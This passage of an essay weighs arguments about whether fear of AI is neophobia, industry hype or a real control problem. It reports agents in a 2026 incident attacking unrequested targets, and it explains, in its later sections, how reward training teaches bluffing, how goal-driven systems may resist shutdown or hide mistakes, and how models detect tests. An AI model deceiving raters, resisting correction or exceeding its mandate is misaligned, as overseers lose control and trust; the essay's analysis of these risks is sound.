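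Mueller's complaint also weakens his own list. Morgenthau was certain of disaster, so his error is little evidence against somebody who thinks disaster probably won't happen but is too likely to ignore.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, objects instead that such numbers have no basis. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) reports that Pinker dismissed the odds given by the blogger Scott Alexander as "moods with decimal points". If he is right, a confident figure of nearly zero has no more basis than the figure of 10%.

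In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) mocks *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker observes that 2027, which Alexander and his co-writers had named as their single most likely year, was about six weeks away. The clarification that Landau-Taylor quotes shows that they meant the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027, their timetable will look worse, but the prediction of extinction will still be untested.

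### Why people might predict doom anyway

Landau-Taylor gives a social explanation for the recurring alarms. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two, based on looser assumptions, which they carefully label as such. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without those caveats, and the public hears that respected experts expect the end of the world.

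Shermer (2026), in *AI Apocalypse Redux*, offers an evolutionary explanation instead. He imagines Lucy, a small upright primate in Africa three million years ago, who hears a rustle in the grass. If she assumes it is a predator and it is only the wind, the false alarm does her little harm, but if she ignores a real predator, it may eat her. Those who assumed the worst were more likely to survive, and their descendants tend to find meaningful patterns even in noise. Shermer calls this tendency "patternicity" and uses "agenticity" for the further tendency to assume that an agent with intentions is behind the pattern.

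Shermer's modern example comes from November 2026. Within days, Microsoft and several large American banks had outages, a classified network at the National Security Agency went down, and the aviation authority grounded flights across the country. Some people suspected a single hidden cause, perhaps terrorists or out-of-control AI. Shermer found more ordinary explanations, including a software bug at Microsoft and a network that overloaded while engineers upgraded its routers.

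Agenticity explains rumours like these well. It explains less convincingly why a computer scientist would worry about loss of control, since the scientist isn't guessing at the cause of a strange noise. Engineers build some AI systems to pursue goals, so attributing goals to them is not obviously the same mistake as attributing goals to the wind. Lucy's habit was also a good one, given the consequences of her two possible mistakes.

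Fiction may shape the fear of AI. In an earlier essay, Shermer lists the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, with Frankenstein's monster and Skynet, the computer network in *The Terminator*. He grants that worries about AI go beyond these stories, but he thinks they are still versions of a very old myth about people who play God with technology until they lose control of it. The AI researcher Erik Larson argues in Mind Matters (2025) that the story of an AI apocalypse persists because it draws on older mythology, not because evidence supports it. He says that even technical talk of "alignment" and "superintelligence" ends up treating machines as people.

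A catchy word can also help spread fear. Boran traces "Frankenfood" to an English professor's joke in a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*, and says the word fed a decade of alarm and trade disputes over genetically modified crops. George Gaskell of the London School of Economics later reported that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear of such foods, while the actual risk did not.

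Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat repeated references to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as one sign of panicky writing about AI, at least when they are followed by sympathy for violence or for "stopping the machine". But some of the people they quote as extreme reject the films' version of the danger. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, wrote that if superintelligence drove humanity extinct, the cause would probably be a competent system with the wrong goals, not one that had "turned evil or conscious".

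It is also hard to tell whether the films cause the fear or result from it. Landau-Taylor thinks the idea that nonhuman minds would compete with humans is obvious and has inspired stories of robot uprisings since the play *R.U.R.* in 1920.

In the CSIS essay, Lewis traces fear of AI to nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that they ended people's faith that science always improves life, and that films such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla* then taught audiences to expect ruin from uncontrolled science. He adds that the attacks of 11 September, the financial crisis of 2008 and failed wars in the Middle East damaged confidence that democracies can manage change, and that frightening stories do well on the internet. This is plausible, but he offers no data to support it, such as evidence that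 people who saw more of these films are more afraid of AI.

Lewis's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his claim that every past panic proved wrong. He believes the fear of nuclear war was justified, and that the risk fell because governments dismantled so many warheads. Landau-Taylor disagrees with him about the facts, and thinks a nuclear war might kill a hundred million people and still leave survivors to rebuild. Two leading defenders of the false-alarm view therefore differ on whether its most famous case was a false alarm.

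They also disagree about when the disposition began. Shermer puts it millions of years ago, Lewis in 1945 and Landau-Taylor after 1918. Landau-Taylor's date is a problem for the claim that AI fear is neophobia. If it is right, city dwellers from the 1860s on saw trains, factories and electric light transform their lives without predicting the end of the world, and it was the First World War that changed people's minds.

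### What panic costs

Some critics object to false alarms mainly because of how governments respond to them. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, argued in a 2013 law review article on technopanics that exaggerated threats push governments towards a precautionary principle, under which people may not use a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. Society then loses the benefits of inventions that were never dangerous.

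He applies the same reasoning in the paper on AI that he wrote with Weiss-Blatt and colleagues for the Abundance Institute, an American group that promotes new technology. "Rhetoric has a cost", they write, because frightened policymakers may pass rules that discourage or stop useful innovation. They also think talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks and probably distorts research funding. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that countries be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and a call by the editor Michael Cuenco for an indefinite ban on AI. They object to scare tactics, but grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue reasonably.

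Lewis expects that badly drafted AI rules would stifle economies and hurt the poor more than elites. But his best example of an earlier false alarm is the fear that automation will destroy jobs, which has little to do with whether people can switch a machine off.

Critics have used Covid as a recent case to liken AI fear both to too much deference to official warnings and to too little. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that when states act to prevent a catastrophe, feedback weakens because officials can call their failures necessary and keep their reasons secret. It says the pandemic gives little reason to trust regulators to do better with AI. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, compares people who fear AI with the anti-vaxxers, who were afraid of the remedy and suspected a plot behind it.

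Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes a practical case against rushed regulation. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agree on very little but both think existing law can deal with most dangers from AI. Lind would adapt that law where necessary and regulate AI according to its use, because he says there is no "one" AI, only a tool with particular uses in medicine, commerce, defence and so on. This approach would work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but it is less clear which sector's regulator would be responsible for a system that escaped its developer's control before anyone had put it to use.

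Pinker has long worried that warnings of catastrophe may damage morale. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* reproduces a passage citing a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, given such a bleak future, people should focus on taking care of themselves and their loved ones. This is a reason to phrase warnings carefully, but the survey does not show that warnings caused the attitude, since gloomy people may be more inclined to believe them.

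### Replies

Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the sceptics have also been wrong. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This progress also weakens Shermer's 2017 article, which relied partly on AI having developed more slowly than people predicted.

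All this narrows the gap that Landau-Taylor complained of between what is possible and what is near, though it doesn't show that capable AI will escape control. Besides citing past alarms, Pinker makes an argument about AI itself, which is what Landau-Taylor asks both sides for. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

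A more basic weakness of Mueller's list is that most of it concerns whether governments would go to war. Grew and Morgenthau misjudged how the great powers would behave, which has little bearing on whether engineers can keep control of a machine more capable than they are. One of his cases does involve a new machine, although he presents it as a fear of chemical weapons. He quotes a British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, saying that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The longer passage that Landau-Taylor prints, from a 1932 debate, shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft.

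Mueller also quotes a *New York Times* editorial as a reason for calm: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." But a society usually decides to restrain something after somebody has warned that it is dangerous. Morgenthau was wrong to say that nothing could be done, but Amodei and others who want to slow AI down are asking for the kind of restraint that Mueller thinks possible.

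Other defenders of the view make similar admissions. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed apocalypses, then explains that wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s. According to *Harvard psychologist* in Becker's Hospital Review, Pinker has compared some modern fears to the Y2K bug, the date error that people expected to crash computers at the start of 2000. Pitcher, who worked on the bug in Britain's Cabinet Office, says the disasters did not happen "because we were on top of it". If he is right, Y2K was a real problem that people fixed in time, not a false alarm like grey goo. Pitcher thinks regulated markets can keep AI safe too, as they have nuclear power stations. That may be so, but saying the danger is manageable is a more modest claim than saying there is none.

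Like Luccioni and LaCroix, Boran notes that the loudest warnings now come from the people who build AI, and calls this a new development worth watching. Pitcher is more suspicious, writing that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry says it will kill us all, because the attention brings in investment.

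## The view that the alarm is manufactured

Pitcher suspects that people in the industry raise the alarm to attract money, which is a different charge from neophobia. Critics who call AI fear neophobia think the people giving the warning are frightened of a new technology, while those who call the alarm manufactured think they are enthusiasts for the technology who find other people's fear useful. The two charges can hardly both be true of the same chief executive, since someone who fears new technology is unlikely to spend billions of dollars building it. But they could both be true of different people, if executives were deliberately stoking fear in a public already nervous about anything new.

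Some critics think companies use the alarm to advertise their products, and others think companies use it to get rules that keep out competitors. President Trump and some of his allies see it as a political plot.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

Many of these critics were responding to events in September 2026. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

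Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, but made no such commitment to slow down.

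Rivals agreed the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators too. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposals.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paid subscribers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the complaint traces the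 coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The suit is about collusion, and the plaintiffs do not object if each company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't say the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

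### Danger as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. O'Connell, in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), also thinks that apocalyptic ideas help the industry attract investment.

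Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts boosters' exaggerated claims about a technology but judges it bad instead of good. He was complaining mostly about academics, journalists and other critics, so alarm can be criti-hype even if nobody at a company planned it.

The science writer Philip Ball gives a broader version of the argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the November 2026 issue of Prospect. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create technologies most people can't understand. If AI is dangerous because geniuses made it, anyone who warns about it is also praising the people who built it. Ball thinks journalists have helped by assuming that those who make the technology must know best. Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar point in sociological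 terms with their idea of an inverted panic.

Like Luccioni and LaCroix, Ball thinks that talk of rogue agents helps companies escape blame. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he objects to reports that the model in the Hugging Face incident had "gone rogue", "like some silicon serial killer". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Amodei, by contrast, used the incident to argue that outsiders should supervise the companies more closely.

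Neither Ball nor Serazio accuses the people giving the warnings of lying. Ball believes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were acting in good faith, and that the tech giants now seem to believe their own myth. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that the risks can also be real. This makes their view easier to defend but weaker as an objection to the warnings. If an engineer sincerely reports a danger and the company's share price goes up, the rise is no evidence that the engineer is wrong.

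Serazio's own research also suggests that the industry does not use danger to sell AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Such commercials show AI being used to organise book clubs and write children's fan letters. The warnings may be aimed at investors instead, but neither Serazio nor O'Connell offers evidence that the warnings led investors to pay more.

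### Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks companies want protection from competitors. His *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) has a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", which borrows a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they made money selling it illegally. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, treats Yandle's idea as an extension of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains heavy influence over the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

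In Andreessen's account, which SiliconANGLE (2023) summarises, the Baptists are people who spread a moral panic about AI and the bootleggers are people who take advantage of it. He thus attributes the alarm to both neophobia and self-interest, since he thinks Luddites appear whenever there is a new technology. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That July he said big companies wanted a barrier so high that only firms with "fleets of lawyers" could be in the business. When Fortune (2023) asked which companies he meant, his firm declined to give examples.

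Safety rules could plausibly favour large AI companies over small ones. If every new model needed a safety assessment costing ten million dollars, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with five million dollars in the bank would have to close. Altman told American lawmakers in May 2023 that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, but he added, "We still need them to comply with things." That year Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also defended keeping the details of its models secret, and said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition.

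Critics have since made the same charge against Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, accused the company of "regulatory capture" in a post on X. After Amodei's essay in September 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing to stop open source and concentrate power with Anthropic.

Yandle's model explains how a rule gets enough support to pass, not whether the rule is needed. Alcohol damaged people's livers whether or not bootleggers profited from a ban. The model also requires sincere Baptists. Andreessen's firm, a16z, describes advocacy groups as a mixture of idealists who "think they're protecting the public" and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. To show that the idealists are mistaken, a critic has to answer their arguments, not just point to the opportunists.

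Andreessen also has a financial interest. According to TIME, his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, and strict regulation might cost those companies a great deal. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest would have to dismiss Andreessen's reassurance for the same reason.

### Trump, Sacks and the "hoax"

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and came from "negative forces", whom he did not identify, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), he called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Speaking by phone to a technology conference in Los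 Angeles, he said that "the robots will not be taking over".

Sacks had already attributed alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. On their podcast, he and his co-hosts suggested that the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

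Parts of this are true of most political causes. Groups that want AI regulation have donors, some of their staff have worked in government, and employees of different companies coordinated publicly on the July statement. But a plot requires people to spread a claim they know is false or don't care about, and Basu reports no evidence of that from Trump or Sacks. Musk also fits the theory poorly, because he spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024 and still endorsed Amodei's call.

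Trump also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. That is hard to answer for anyone who thinks the executives are only after money. Believers in a plot can answer that the executives are really working for Trump's opponents. A simpler answer is that some of them think the danger is real.

Sacks has given another motive that fits badly with a hoax. In a post addressed to Altman and Amodei, he told them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Liability may well be part of their motivation, but a company has reason to fear it only if its products might do such damage. Sacks has therefore conceded that the companies have something real to worry about, though not that they could lose control of AI, since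 the danger he describes may be misuse by a hacker.

### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Versions of the charge differ on whether the companies want regulation. Andreessen thought alarm helped them obtain it, but in the same month as his essay, *Nature*'s editors wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2024) quotes and criticises this passage in *Big bang, low bar*.

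A company could want both if it hoped for rules strict enough to stop newcomers but too weak to hinder its own work. Anthropic's requests only partly fit this pattern. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would let the government block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe. That would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI before it restricted any start-up. She also asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China, which would hold back foreign competitors.

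Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played down the risks of their products. They think it would be a risky strategy for AI companies to exaggerate theirs, since frightened voters and policymakers would probably want more regulation straight away. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so readers who judge arguments by motive should discount this one too.)

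Some companies have accepted commercial setbacks. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In September Altman said he would delay OpenAI's public share offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. That delay is hard to explain if the warnings were meant to sell those shares, although Altman may also have had other reasons for it.

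Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for permission. It's a fair challenge, but a company that believed its own warnings might still hesitate to slow down alone, because its rivals could overtake it and build the dangerous system anyway. A company that didn't believe them might also like a joint slowdown, since it could spend less on research without losing customers to a faster competitor. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would allow safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A request for coordination is therefore poor evidence of whether a company believes its warnings. A long and expensive slowdown by one company acting alone would be much better evidence. OpenAI's decision about Astra comes closest, but the company cited cybersecurity as its reason, not loss of control.

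### Warnings from before the companies and outside them

The companies did not invent the idea that AI might escape human control, which Turing raised on the radio decades before any of them existed. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the present worry to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, in 2014, before OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were founded. Ball acknowledges this history, and finds it odd that Coxon's posts had such an impact, since their claims were not new.

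Serazio similarly opens by describing the 2023 pause letter as if it were recent, then reveals that hundreds of billions of dollars have been invested since. He means that the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the sums have grown. But if people were giving much the same warning before most of the money arrived, the money can't be the main reason they believe it.

The companies may still have made the idea popular. New Lines Magazine argued that the hype and the panic came from the same people, naming Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It suggested that a cynic might say predictions of Armageddon kept both men in the news. It conceded that they might believe the predictions, and that an idea is not wrong just because it started in a niche web forum.

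Many people who warn about AI have no AI company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society groups joined executives in signing a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Price gives the example of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Hinton left Google before speaking out, and neither his reasons nor Bengio's depend on an AI company's share price.

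Critics can extend the charge to professors, who also gain grants, audiences and book sales from a frightening subject. But professors and journalists who say the fear is overblown can gain the same things, so the motive can't show which side is right.

Price compares the attacks on motive with what happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and a NASA official replied that he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay the launch. Price argues that a good safety procedure filters out attacks on the character and motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice.

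When Amodei describes what unreleased models can do, his interests matter, because people partly have to take his word for it. Sacks told him and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and neither does the public. Outside evaluators with real access would reduce this problem. Amodei's interests matter much less when he repeats an argument that Russell or Bostrom published years ago, because anyone can read the argument and check it for mistakes.

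### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that, whatever the companies intend, talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Ball lists fraud, child pornography, copyright violations and deepfakes, and cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports the linguist Emily Bender's view that companies are telling people to "look over here" and never mind environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Albergotti worries in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss economic and social upheaval.

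Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if these effects occur, they distract from the harms of today.

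They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. Executives in many industries dominate policy debates without mentioning extinction. Companies also respond to present harms when their brands are at stake. In February 2024, for example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

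Against the second premise, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since work on one risk can help with another. They admit some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Their examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while other people talk about extinction, but not how much more the politicians would have done without that talk.

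Experiments can address that kind of question, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, with no one taking part twice. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

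The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument were right, the headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how much those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
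| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the chance that some of so many tests would look significant by luck. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 in February was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42 in May supports the argument, but its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall didn't recur in the larger June study. Whatever headlines they saw, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

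The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Five headlines are also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. And Stilgoe's smokescreen could still distract editors, funders and legislators even if ordinary readers stay as worried about deepfakes as before. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks to address, whereas participants could rate every risk as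 highly as they liked.

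## The view that the danger is real and the concern is not about newness

Neither the motives of AI companies nor the effect of headlines on readers can settle whether people could really lose control of AI. Researchers who think they could give an argument that runs, in outline, like this:

1. AI systems may become much more capable than people.
2. Developers train these systems by rewarding measured success, and what they measure can differ from what people want.
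3. Whatever goal a capable system has, it can usually achieve more by gaining resources and by preventing people from stopping it.
4. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will stay under human control.

If all of this is true, anyone who builds such a system risks losing control of it. The argument would apply just as well to a kind of machine that had existed for a century, because it doesn't rely on AI being new.

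### How reward could lead to resistance

Paul Christiano thinks machines far more capable than people could arrive very soon. He used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend, and he joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, each improvement will supply more and better researchers to find the next one. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. He calls the evidence very uncertain, because diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power might slow this process. He thinks full automation of AI research could be several months or several years away.

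An AI's great ability would be less of a concern if developers could say exactly what they wanted it to do. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. With modern AI, the problem is often how a model's output is scored during training. Christiano helped invent a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings.

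Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question. If it admits that, raters give it 4 out of 10. If it bluffs, they give it 9 when they believe the bluff and 0 when they catch it. Raters who catch 30% of bluffs will give bluffing an average of 6.3, so training will teach the chatbot to bluff, even though nobody at the company intended it.

The company could hire better raters. If they catch 60% of bluffs, bluffing earns only 3.6 on average, and admitting ignorance becomes the better policy. But honesty earns more than bluffing only where raters catch more than five bluffs in nine. On questions too hard for the raters to check, the chatbot still does better by bluffing, and a more capable chatbot will write bluffs that are harder to catch. The company may think it has trained the chatbot to be honest in general, when the chatbot has learned to be honest only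 where its bluffs are likely to be caught.

According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton call Christiano's own method a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

Systems that carry out long plans in the world are a larger worry than chatbots that bluff, which don't threaten civilisation. Suppose a company sets such a system to maximise the company's sales for the year. The system will sell less if somebody switches it off in June, and it will probably sell more if it gets more money and computers. A plan that includes avoiding the off switch therefore leads to more sales than one that doesn't. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

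It also explains why correcting a mistake could be difficult. If the company notices that the system is misleading customers and tries to give it a different goal, the change will get in the way of its current goal. A system that planned well enough might hide the problem or resist the correction.

However, a system can have a reason to avoid being switched off without acting on it. A chess program would win more games if nobody switched it off, but it does nothing about this because it considers only moves on the board. The argument applies to systems that can represent their operators and the off switch in their plans, and that pursue some outcome steadily enough for the switch to matter. How far present training produces such systems is an empirical question. Christiano says it has long seemed theoretically possible that training for reward would lead AI agents to seek power and cover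 their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest this is more than theoretical.

Researchers have several ideas for controlling very capable AI systems, but none that they can rely on. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of working on a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while improving one another, but testing may not reveal whether they have succeeded. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

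Hinton compares people supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. The comparison slightly understates people's abilities, since they can inspect a machine's workings, run it thousands of times and use other machines to watch it. But those methods have to work on systems that are better than their inspectors at recognizing an inspection. Nobody has a reliable method today. Someone may find one, but anyone who builds a superintelligence before then is taking a risk.

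### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Field reports that Hinton, like his colleagues, assumed for most of his career that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he had expected this to take 30 to 50 years or longer but no longer thought so.

His main reason came from comparing computers with brains. He told *MIT Technology Review* that month that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that the models might have a better way of learning than people do.

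AI models can share what they learn much faster than people can. Yoshua Bengio takes up this point of Hinton's in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), where he writes that speech carries about 39 bits a second. A network link of 100 gigabits a second carries more than two billion times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one bit of speech may convey far more than one bit of a neural network's settings. But unlike a thousand students, a thousand copies of a model can each study something different and then pool the results. This is why Hinton and Bengio expect machines that match human intelligence to soon exceed it.

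Bengio's change of mind was slower, and he has described it in more detail. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument about losing control of superhuman machines. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He was glad other people studied safety, and he went on with his own work.

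When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, its successes impressed him more, because it had mastered language and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 then did noticeably better, probably without a fundamental change in design. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap to human-level AI. He revised his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also began reading more about safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

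ChatGPT, a new product, set off Bengio's concern, and a critic could point to that as a sign of neophobia. But Bengio already knew the argument about control, and he had been ready to dismiss ChatGPT when he first tried it. The program changed his estimate of how soon the argument would matter. His response differs from that of the rat that avoids a block of wood because it wasn't there the day before.

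Bengio thinks his feelings had kept him from worrying. Researchers want to believe their work does good, he writes, so they tend to dismiss the thought that it could be greatly destructive. He told TIME it was as if he had thought all his life that he was doing good, and then someone told him he had been building a bomb. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) says he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

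His feelings also played a part in the change. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that he didn't take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He says "love, not fear" made him change direction. Affection for a grandchild explains why he gave up his old research plans better than it explains his forecast, which he based on what the models could do, so his account gives only limited support to the suspicion that the whole concern is emotional.

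None of this shows that Bengio is right. A conclusion that goes against someone's own interests can still be false, and Bengio says his thinking probably still contains biases. He asks both sides to avoid overconfidence, and he considers it closed-minded to be certain of doom or to ridicule other people's views as science fiction.

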